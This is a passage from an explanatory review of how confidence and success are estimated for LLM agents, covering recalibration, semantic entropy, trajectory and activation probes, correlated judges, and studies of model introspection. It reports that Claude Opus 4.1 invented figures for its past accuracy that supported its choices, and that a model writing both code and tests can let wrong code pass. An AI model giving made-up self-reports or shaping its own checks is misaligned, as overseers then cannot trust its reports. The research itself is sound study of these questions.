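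An agent that states many different numbers needs a curve instead of two replacements. A common choice is Platt scaling, which works on the log-odds of the stated probability *p*:

$$\hat p = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + c\right).$$

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and *a* and *c* are fitted to past outcomes. With *a* = 0.47 and *c* = −1.04, the curve turns 90% into 50% and 60% into 30%, and it would turn 75% into about 37%. As long as *a* is positive, the runs stay in the same order. Temperature scaling is the special case where *c* is 0. It can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other, so it can't turn this agent's 60% into 30%.

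Ranking the runs better takes information that the stated number does not contain.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that gives a different date each time someone asks the same question is probably guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a score for detecting confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

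The procedure starts by sampling *k* answers to one question. A smaller language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same cluster only if each implies the other, so "1961" and "It was 1961" count as one answer. In the version that *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes, the smaller model must give both implications a probability above 50%. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in cluster *j*, the semantic entropy is

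$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j.$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Jasper Johns's commission ten times, giving 1961 six times, 1969 three times and 1965 once. The entropy of these answers is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30, the logarithm of 10, if they all differed. Dividing by that maximum gives a score between 0 and 1, here 0.39. Some versions, such as the one in *CoE* (2026), weight the answers by their token probabilities instead of counting them.

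According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level measures on both open questions and longer texts. But a score of 0.39 doesn't mean a 39% chance of error, so a user who wants a probability has to recalibrate the score on past answers.

Semantic entropy misses consistent mistakes, such as common misconceptions. A model that answers 1961 all ten times has an entropy of 0, even though the right answer is 1969. Token probabilities could in principle catch some of these mistakes, because a model can repeat an answer to which it gives a fairly low probability. *CoE* also compares different models' answers, because models can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with one another.

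This sampling method is hard to extend from single answers to an agent's complete runs. In *LProp* (2026), each sampling baseline needed ten complete runs. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, consider this too expensive for long tasks. A variant that needs less computation uses a classifier trained to predict the entropy, but even a perfect prediction would still miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

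It's also unclear when two runs count as the same. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey that includes its own experiments, point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task as well as their meaning. Two agents might fix the same bug by editing different files, and neither is necessarily confused. Oh and colleagues note that high uncertainty about the next step doesn't show whether an agent lacks knowledge or is choosing among several good options.

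### The record of a run

A single run already leaves a long record. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced, uses the token probabilities from every step of it. The method reduces these to 48 numbers of four kinds:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it varies within a step
- its level in the first and last steps
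- the shape of the run, such as the number of steps

A logistic model then combines the numbers, which form the list **x**, into a probability of success:

$$\hat p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b).$$

The method fits the weights **w** and the constant *b* to past runs with known outcomes. One version sets many of the weights to zero to avoid fitting noise. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. Neural networks trained on 100 to 400 runs did worse, and their results varied more.

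The researchers tested HTC mainly on agents that write Python code to call tools such as web search. The table gives the ECE, Brier score and AUROC on three of their eight sets of tasks. HLE consists of questions that are hard even for experts.

| Tasks | Stated confidence | Average token probability | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 / 0.196 / 0.655 | 0.110 / 0.193 / 0.692 | 0.068 / 0.140 / 0.752 |
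| GPQA | 0.454 / 0.523 / 0.593 | 0.414 / 0.402 / 0.649 | 0.102 / 0.213 / 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 / 0.531 / 0.614 | 0.685 / 0.560 / 0.551 | 0.031 / 0.090 / 0.644 |

HTC improved the AUROC over stated confidence by 0.03 to 0.11. The gains in ECE look much larger, but they partly reflect that HTC was trained on past outcomes, while the stated confidence was not adjusted to them. A fairer test would have recalibrated the stated confidence with Platt scaling. Zhang and colleagues did apply temperature scaling to the token probabilities, but on HLE it only lowered the ECE to 0.433. That is roughly the expected result if the agent was nearly always wrong and temperature scaling couldn't push its scores below 50%.

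The Brier score of 0.090 on HLE also needs to be compared with a baseline. The figures in the table suggest that the agent succeeded about 10% of the time, and a constant forecast of 10% would then also score about 0.09.

The most useful single feature usually came from the first or last step. Features from those two steps dominated on GPQA, but on SimpleQA, changes between steps and variation within steps mattered about as much.

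HTC needs token probabilities, but Oh and colleagues note that most of the strongest models don't consistently provide them. Simple averages of token probabilities can also be poor signals. In their trial on simulated customer service tasks, two such averages had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66, and average stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69.

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) predicts the outcome of an agent's run from the content of its record. It represents each action and each response from the environment as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, so a run becomes a path. Successful and failed runs of the same task took different paths. A simple classifier trained separately for each task predicted the outcomes of new runs with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The classifier needs earlier runs of the same task, so it suits a company that repeats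 one procedure thousands of times but not a user with a new bug.

### One number from many steps

When an agent gives a confidence score at every step, scoring the whole run requires reducing those scores to one number. If the scores are 95%, 60%, 90% and 85%, the last value is 85%, the mean is 82.5% and the minimum is 60%. Taking the last value assumes that the end of the run reflects everything before it, while taking the minimum treats the run as only as reliable as its lowest-scoring step.

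*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the results for a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting.

| | Last value | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: AUROC | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
| ALFWorld: ECE | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 |
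| ALFWorld: Brier score | 0.258 | 0.272 | 0.236 |
| WebShop: AUROC | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 |
| WebShop: ECE | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| WebShop: Brier score | 0.288 | 0.305 | 0.298 |

The last value ranked the runs best by a wide margin, and the minimum had the lowest ECE. The minimum can never exceed the other two, so it tends to lower an overconfident agent's ECE even if it adds no information. The minimum probably ranks runs badly because an agent can be unsure where to look for a mug, find it two steps later and finish the task.

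None of the six Brier scores was better than the score a constant forecast would have earned. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of the ALFWorld tasks and 29.3% of the WebShop tasks, so always forecasting those rates would have scored about 0.231 and 0.207. A user who has past outcomes should take the last value and recalibrate it, because recalibration can improve a poor ECE but not a poor ranking.

Multiplying the scores looks like the natural choice if every step has to go right. For the four scores above, the product is 44%. But Lin and colleagues show that this can fail even when every step's score is perfectly calibrated. In their example, a run has two steps that depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 50% is calibrated for both, and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If one step needs heads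 and the other tails, it never succeeds. In general, for two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

On ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that steps tended to succeed or fail together, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the run's success rate. Inflated step scores have the opposite effect, because they raise the product. The two errors may cancel, but confirming that requires checking outcomes.

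### Activations inside the network

Token probabilities reflect only the last stage of a model's computation, while a probe uses the activations that precede them. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested whether activations predict success better than token probabilities do. They used three coding environments, with 200 Bash shell tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python functions. The agents ran on three small Qwen and DeepSeek models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, and had at most ten turns per task.

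At each step, the researchers took the final layer's activations at the last token of the agent's command, before the environment executed it. They left out the closing "submit" command so that the probe couldn't learn from how a run ended. They averaged the activations over each run's steps and compressed the average into 64 numbers. A logistic model, followed by Platt scaling, turned these into a probability of success. The researchers fitted every part of this procedure on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every run had been tested.

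The probe was compared with HTC and with the average token probability after recalibration. The table gives the AUROC and Brier score for the Bash tasks. The second column is the Brier score from always forecasting the pass rate.

| Model (pass rate) | Constant forecast | Token probability | HTC | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B (33.5%) | 0.223 | 0.627 / 0.218 | 0.743 / 0.196 | 0.814 / 0.162 |
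| Qwen 7B (30.3%) | 0.211 | 0.510 / 0.216 | 0.575 / 0.221 | 0.704 / 0.190 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B (22.5%) | 0.174 | 0.482 / 0.175 | 0.698 / 0.165 | 0.650 / 0.167 |

For DeepSeek, the recalibrated token probability had an ECE of only 0.006, but its AUROC of 0.482 was slightly worse than guessing. The raw score carried almost no information about success, so the fitted curve assigned nearly every run the overall pass rate. Selecting by ECE alone would have led to the least useful score in the table.

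The probe had a higher AUROC than HTC in eight of nine comparisons across the three environments. The exception was DeepSeek on Bash, where HTC led by 0.05. That comparison includes only 45 successful runs, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Mammen and colleagues also tested a second internal method, which measures how far the activations move between steps. For DeepSeek on Bash, it had an AUROC of 0.727, higher than both the probe and HTC.

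The experiment didn't include stated confidence as a baseline, so it doesn't show that a probe beats asking the agent. "Internal" here means that an outside classifier, trained on hundreds of labelled runs, read information from inside the network. The agent may be unable to report that information. A probe also needs access to the activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

Another doubt is that each model attempted each task only once, so such a probe could succeed by detecting which tasks are easy, without detecting anything about how a particular run went. Suppose an agent passes an easy task in nine of ten attempts and a hard task in one of ten. A score that depends only on how easy the task is has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 among runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) trains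 probes on the activations after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns, then tests them on tasks that were not in the training data by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task.

A score that reflects only a task's difficulty can help a user decide which tasks to give an agent, but it can't help them choose the best of ten attempts at one task.

Probes can also predict failure during a run, so runs that are likely to fail can be stopped early to save computation. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a probe predicted the failure of a small Qwen model on WebShop with an AUROC of 0.591 after the first round and 0.896 after the third. In a text-based crafting game, probes on two Qwen models reached 0.81 and 0.86 after the first round. However, the agent has done very little after one round, so a probe may mostly be detecting hard tasks.

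### Checking the world

After an agent's run, a program can check the outcome by running code or looking up files and bookings. The state check in the browser-agent experiment is one example. Such a check measures the outcome rather than confidence. If success is defined as passing the check, there is no probability left to estimate.

Most checks cover only part of what the user wants, so their results are evidence of whether a run is right, and someone must still work out how often runs that pass are right. Lin and colleagues describe code as a favourable case because tests and type checkers can settle part of whether a run is right without relying on the model.

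Checks can also be wrong. Mammen and colleagues found 19 SQL tasks whose official reference answers were malformed or inconsistent, and removed them because correct work could have been marked as failure. And a check on the final state comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong person. Before such an action, a user needs an estimate of the probability that it is correct.

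### When the tasks change

Every fitted score depends on new runs resembling the old ones. Suppose the 100-task agent gets a harder set of tasks. It again states 90% on 60 of them but now passes only 20, a rate of 33%. The user still corrects each 90% to 50%, which is now 17 points too high. The agent states the same confidence as before, so only new outcomes can reveal the problem. If the correction still held, 20 or fewer passes out of 60 would occur less than 1% of the time.

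If the user knows the new overall pass rate, a standard adjustment is to multiply the odds of success by

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})},$$

where π is the pass rate. Suppose the agent still passes 12 of the 40 tasks on which it states 60%. The overall pass rate has then fallen from 42% to 32%, and *r* is 0.65. The adjustment turns 50% into 39%, which is much closer to the true 33%. But it also turns 30% into 22%, although that group's pass rate is still 30%. The adjustment would be right only if the odds had fallen by the same factor in both groups.

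Zhang and colleagues tested how well HTC transfers by fitting it on one set of questions and applying it unchanged to another. The table compares the result with HTC fitted on the second set.

| Fitted on → applied to | ECE: fitted on target | ECE: transferred | AUROC: fitted on target | AUROC: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
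| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Some transfers, such as the one from SimpleQA to HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, worked as well as fitting on the target. But when the score was transferred from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to HLE, the ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504 while the AUROC stayed the same. The transferred score still ranked the runs as well as before, but its confidence differed from the actual success rate by about 50 percentage points on average.

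Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the different reasoning that multiple-choice questions require. A simpler explanation is that HLE is much harder. A model fitted where most runs succeed will give high probabilities everywhere, and lowering its constant *b* might correct most of the error. Lowering *b* would not be enough for the transfer to GPQA, where the ranking also got worse.

Similarity between the datasets poorly predicted whether transfer would work. HLE is close to MMLU-Pro on the 48 features, so a user might reasonably have expected that transfer to work.

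Fitting on a wider mix of tasks helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC on seven task sets together and applied it to GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants that often require several tools. This broader version had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version fitted on GAIA itself. However, its Brier score was worse (0.245 compared with 0.233), and so was its AUROC (0.647 compared with 0.686). Reporting 50% for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.25, so the broader version added very little information.

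### When the agent changes

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined how safe it is for a company to keep its old scoring system when it switches to a new model. The study used 4,989 public runs by ten models on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The predictor uses the actions and results so far to separately estimate the probability that the run will succeed and the probability that it will fail. When either reaches 95%, that outcome becomes the prediction, and the run could be stopped there to save money. Cao trained the predictor on runs from nine models and applied it to runs from the tenth, repeating this until each model had been left out once.

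The predictor made 2,465 early decisions that a run would succeed. Its average confidence in these was 96.6%, and 94.6% were correct. Its 357 decisions that a run would fail were less reliable. Its average confidence in those was 96.1%, but only 85.4% were correct.

The average error for predicted successes was small, but for GPT-5 mini the predictor's confidence was 19 points too high. Only 78.3% of the GPT-5 mini runs that the predictor marked as successes succeeded. This model accounted for about a tenth of all runs marked as successes but nearly two fifths of those marked wrongly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the predictor's confidence in predicted failures was 11 points too high.

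Cao then tested whether differences in the models' pass rates or in the training data explained these errors. Cao applied the odds adjustment using each model's true pass rate, and also trained predictors on eight models and applied each one to both of the remaining two. The typical errors were still 14 points for GPT-5 mini and 11 for Claude Opus 4.6, and they persisted when Cao changed the tasks and the stopping threshold.

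The audit did not find that predictors generally fail on new agents. When the same predictor scored two unfamiliar models, its calibration errors on them typically differed by 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. Both differences were below the 5 points that Cao had set in advance as one requirement for calling the problem broad. The two large errors also weren't replicated on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, but that test was weak because the predictor was never confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini, and the 45 decisions for Claude left a range of possible errors from −11 to +26 points.

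Nothing about GPT-5 mini indicated the problem in advance. A predictor will probably still work when a user moves it to a new agent, but the user can only find out by collecting outcomes from that agent.

Gill and colleagues report better transfer with a system that learns from a few example runs each time. It generalised to tasks and models absent from its training and confidently predicted success long before the runs ended. This is consistent with Cao's result, since Cao's predictor lacked examples with known outcomes when it was applied to a new model.

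### Where the outcomes come from

All these methods require knowing which past runs succeeded. Estimating a group's pass rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 outcomes from that group when the rate is near 50%. An agent's user may not have that many, and a new version of the agent may come out before they collect enough. Histories from other models can supply some of the missing data, as in the correctness models of Xiao and colleagues.

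Selective inspection can also bias a log. If a user inspects only the runs with low scores, the log will contain no outcomes for the runs with high scores, which the user accepted unchecked. Inspecting a random sample of all runs avoids this, but the user then has to check some runs that look fine.

Scores given partway through a run are also hard to test, because someone has to judge whether each step was right. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that evaluate every turn. Scores can instead be tested against the run's final outcome, but few runs reach the late steps. Lin and colleagues found that pooling all steps can hide overconfidence that appears only late in long runs, so they recommend reporting each stage separately. In their experiments, an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

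Another language model often judges whether the agent succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each agent's answer with the reference answer, and its judgments matched those of human experts in 90% to 95% of cases, so 5% to 10% of the labels may be wrong. If these errors are mostly in one direction, they could shift the measured success rate by more than HTC's reported ECE of 0.031 on HLE.

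### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Gemini had the reference answer in front of it. A judge that must assess new work without one is in a harder position, especially if it resembles the agent. Suppose a judge approves 90% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, and the agent passes 42% of its tasks. After an approval, the probability that the run succeeded is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.42}{0.90 \times 0.42 + 0.30 \times 0.58} \approx 68\%.$$

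If a second judge with the same error rates also approves, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, the probability rises to 87%. If the second judge always repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 68%. Lin and colleagues point out that in any group of agents, perfectly correlated votes count as one vote, however many there are. Models that share training data may make the same mistakes without communicating.

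Errors a judge shares with the agent are worse than errors judges share with each other, because they make even the first approval less informative. Suppose half of the agent's failures come from misreading an instruction, and the judge misreads it the same way and approves all of those runs. If the judge still approves 30% of the other failures, it approves 65% of failures overall, and an approval raises the probability of success only from 42% to 50%. Someone who had measured the judge's error rates on a different agent would expect an approval to raise it to 68%.

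Running tests is a reliable check on an agent's code only if the tests are independent of the model that wrote the code. When the same model writes both, it can misread an instruction the same way in each, and the wrong code then passes.

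## Does a model know anything about its own correctness that an outsider cannot learn?

An outside judge may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. The agent's own report would be a valuable addition if it drew on privileged knowledge, meaning information that no judge could find in the record of the run. People seem to have some knowledge of this kind. For example, a student can often tell whether they remembered an exam answer or guessed it, while the examiner sees only the answer.

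A model's self-reports can be accurate even if they contain nothing an outsider couldn't learn. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who looks at the thermometer. Similarly, a model's low confidence on a question about an obscure painter may reflect only how hard the question looks, which any other model could also estimate.

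The test therefore has to compare the model with an outsider. Song and colleagues require a model's information about itself to be more reliable than anything a third party could obtain with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a model should predict its own correctness better than an equally able outsider with the same evidence. A more able outsider might predict better simply by knowing the right answers, and one that has seen thousands of graded answers has an advantage over a model that has seen none.

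Crossing two models, *A* and *B*, deals with differences in ability. Let *S*(*A*→*B*) be the AUROC with which *A* predicts *B*'s correctness. The own-model advantage is then

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[S(A{\to}A) - S(B{\to}A) + S(B{\to}B) - S(A{\to}B)\bigr].$$

In Δ, each model appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both as predictor and as target. If one model is generally better at predicting or easier to predict, that difference cancels out as long as the effects are additive. Privileged knowledge would make Δ positive.

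### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao and colleagues made this comparison with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same number of layers of the same width, so training should affect them similarly. Both models answered exam questions from MMLU. The researchers then used roughly 10,000 graded answers from one of the two models to train each model to predict whether that model's answers were correct, and tested the predictions on about 3,500 other questions. In one version the predictor received only the question, as with P(IK), and in the other it also received the answer.

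Llama and Qwen each predicted, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The paper leads with these figures, which are weak evidence because Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate. The table therefore gives the AUROC instead.

| Predictor → target | Question only | Question and answer |
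|---|---|---|
| Llama → Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen → Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama → Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |

These figures give a Δ of +0.01 when the predictor saw only the question and −0.02 when it also saw the answer. Neither value suggests that a model has much useful knowledge of its own correctness. The predictor's ability mattered far more. Qwen answered more questions correctly than Llama, and when it could read Llama's answers, it ranked them much better than Llama did.

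Training might obscure self-knowledge that the models had before, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge their own and one another's answers without any training. The average AUROC was 0.685 when a model judged its own answers and 0.694 when it judged another model's. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, and it judged its own answers least well.

The prompts in these experiments referred to the target model by name, even when the model reading the prompt was the target, and an untrained model may not connect the name with itself. Each judgement also took place in a fresh context. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a model could report immediately after answering, in its own turn.

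### Learning from other models' records

If a model has no special insight into whether its own answers are right, a predictor of correctness might as well learn from the answers of many models. Xiao and colleagues built such a predictor, which they call a generalized correctness model (GCM). They collected eight models' answers to MMLU questions, and a judge with access to the reference answers marked each one right or wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B to read a model's name, a question and that model's answer, and to respond "yes" if the answer was right and "no" otherwise. The probability it gives to "yes" is the confidence score.

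Across the eight models, the GCM had an average AUROC of 0.866 and an ECE of 0.024. Predictors trained on a single model's record had 0.825 and 0.026, so adding the other models' records mainly improved the ranking. Part of the improvement may come from more data, since the GCM was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each single-model predictor.

Removing parts of the input shows what the GCM relies on. For Llama3.1-8B's answers, its AUROC was 0.781 when it saw the question alone, 0.852 when it also saw the chosen option and 0.890 when it saw the full wording of the answer. In the version that saw the chosen option but not the full wording, leaving out the model's name lowered the AUROC by just 0.005. The GCM therefore learned mostly general patterns in which questions are hard, which answers are probably right and how right answers tend to be worded.

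In the paper's baselines, a row labelled as confidence may come from a different model than the one that answered. In the main comparison, the stated-confidence figures for Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-27B come from Qwen models that judged those two models' answers. Three other comparisons use the answering model's own judgement, measured as P(True). The table gives the ECE and then the AUROC.

| Target model | Its own P(True) | GCM |
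|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.200 / 0.584 | 0.025 / 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 / 0.643 | 0.017 / 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 / 0.861 | 0.029 / 0.877 |

The GCM did better on all three, although its training included no answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-32B, its lead in ranking was small. These comparisons can help a user choose a score, but they don't test for privileged knowledge, because the GCM was trained on tens of thousands of graded answers and the models judging themselves were trained on none. Qwen3-8B trained on its own record is a closer match for the GCM, which was built on the same model. It reached an AUROC of 0.835 and an ECE of 0.035, while the GCM reached 0.867 and 0.021 on the same answers.

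The GCM transferred less well to new kinds of questions than to new models. When trained on MMLU and tested on the trivia set TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.896. But it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Some of HTC's transfers showed the same pattern. Recalibrating the GCM on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered its ECE to 0.031.

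### Questions that only one model gets right

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons like these can hide a model's privileged knowledge of its own correctness. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. An outside model with a private signal about its own correctness can therefore use that signal to predict whether the other model is right.

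Suppose each of two models has a private signal that correctly indicates, 70% of the time, whether it is about to answer correctly. If the models agree on 80% of questions and the signals are equally reliable on all of them, the outsider's signal is right about the other model in

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$$

of cases. The model's own signal is only eight points better, and an outsider that is better at recognising hard questions could make up the difference. On the questions where the models disagree, however, the model's own signal is still right 70% of the time and the outsider's only 30%.

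Ashuach and colleagues therefore measured performance on the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. They trained probes to predict whether the target model would be right, using activations from the end of each question, before the model answered. One probe used the target's own activations, and the others used those of outside models given the same question. The researchers trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on the disagreements. Training only on disagreements would have spoiled the comparison, because the target is right on those questions whenever the outside model is wrong. A probe could then have used the outside model's activations to predict whether that model would be right, and reversed the prediction to get the target's result.

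This design removes the information that the two models share. When exactly one model answers a question correctly, the question's general difficulty can't indicate which one, so any information that does must be specific to a model. The gap between the probes exaggerates how much the target's activations reveal, because the outsider's signal about its own correctness now misleads its probe. But that signal would itself be private information, so a consistent gap is still evidence that at least one of the models has some.

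On factual questions, the target's own activations were better in all nine combinations of model and question set. The reported advantage of about 5% is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that a model's own activations closed:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best outsider}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best outsider}}}.$$

In a rerun that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as an outsider, probes on the three original models' own activations beat the best outsider by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, and two of the nine gains were not statistically significant. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap between the best outsider and a perfect score. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outsider and 0.53 for Gemma's own activations. The same calculation puts the own-activation probes between 0.50 and 0.57 in all nine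 cases, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full question sets. These figures are averages across layers. At the best layer, the gains were 0.03 to 0.08.

The private signal on facts thus seems to be real but weak. On the disputed questions, about a fifth of the total, it separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones only slightly better than guessing. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' results, which showed no own-model advantage.

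In mathematics, the target's own activations gave no advantage, even on the disagreements. Outsiders did slightly better on the MATH problem set and better still on GSM1K, though the GSM1K comparisons used only 142 to 216 disputed problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a maths problem is hard because of its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised. The results by layer fit this account. On factual questions, the advantage first appears between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, roughly where models retrieve stored facts, and then grows.

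Timing may also explain the difference. The probes read the activations before the model had written any of its working, which could run to 2,048 tokens. Whether a calculation succeeds depends partly on steps the model has yet to write, so the maths result doesn't show what the activations contain once the work is finished. The success of a long agent run also depends partly on later steps.

### From activations to reports

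Even a strong signal of correctness in the activations would not mean that the model could report it. A probe can find a pattern that no later part of the network uses, much as a blood test can reveal a person's cholesterol level although the person can't feel it. The probe is also an outsider, so what it finds is hidden only from observers who can't inspect the network.

In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness less well than its token probabilities did, which suggests that some information is lost when the model states its confidence.

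A model's choices can show whether it uses an internal signal, even if it reports nothing. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows this idea from experiments that let animals skip a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to get the highest team score. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions, with the model's answers and which ones the teammate got right. If the model can tell what it knows, it should keep the questions it can answer and pass the rest to the teammate.

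Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions outside the game. The analysis measured how closely the model's decisions to answer matched whether it had answered correctly in the earlier test, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty. These signs included topic, question length and, where token probabilities were available, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The measure is a partial correlation, where 0 means no match remains and 1 means a perfect match.

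Many of the models, which were released in 2024 and 2025, scored above zero, and newer ones tended to score higher. But the highest partial correlation across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3, partly because a model's internal uncertainty is only loosely related to whether it is right. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with how widely the model had spread its token probabilities over the answer options in the earlier test. This partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. It fell when Ackerman required models to decide before they could write an answer, but it persisted for most of the models retested.

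The models' decisions were also more closely related to this spread than their stated confidence was. When Ackerman asked the models how sure they were, their answers depended more on visible signs of difficulty than their decisions did and, in most cases, less on the token probabilities. An agent's willingness to act may carry information that its stated probability leaves out, as the contract game of Barkan and colleagues also suggested.

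The explanations that models gave for their decisions were worse still. The prompt did not tell Claude Opus 4.1 which of its earlier answers were right, but the model sometimes invented a score. It put its past accuracy at 22% in one explanation, 36% in another and 64% in others, and the figure tended to support the choice it then made.

The models also used their signals poorly. Nearly 30% of the visible cues that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate at all. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones.

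The Delegate Game does not compare the model with an outside predictor, which limits what it can show about privileged knowledge. Ackerman's controls cover some visible signs of difficulty, but Xiao and colleagues' predictors reached AUROCs of about 0.75 from the question alone, even when predicting other models' correctness. The correlations in the game might therefore reflect difficulty that the controls missed but an outsider could recognise. A stricter analysis would include an outside model's prediction among the controls, to test whether any correlation remained.

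A second game tested whether models can predict their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its usual answer could avoid repeating it. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both multiple-choice sets in a way that none of Ackerman's alternative explanations could account for. The models that did well in this game were generally not the ones that delegated well, so predicting an answer and judging whether it is right may be separate abilities.

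### The wider dispute about introspection

Song and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, rather than to their correctness. They had four models write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than random guessing on either.

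Temperature is hard for a model to introspect on, because it takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities. A model could still infer the temperature from text containing words to which it had assigned low probability, and this should be easier for its own text than for other text. The models showed no sign of this. This is clear evidence against one kind of self-knowledge, but a model's confidence in an answer might be easier to access, because it depends on processing inside the network.

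Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether models have privileged access to the reasons for their behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The measure of an explanation's value is the share of the possible improvement that it delivers:

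$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

The models' own explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced larger gains for all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

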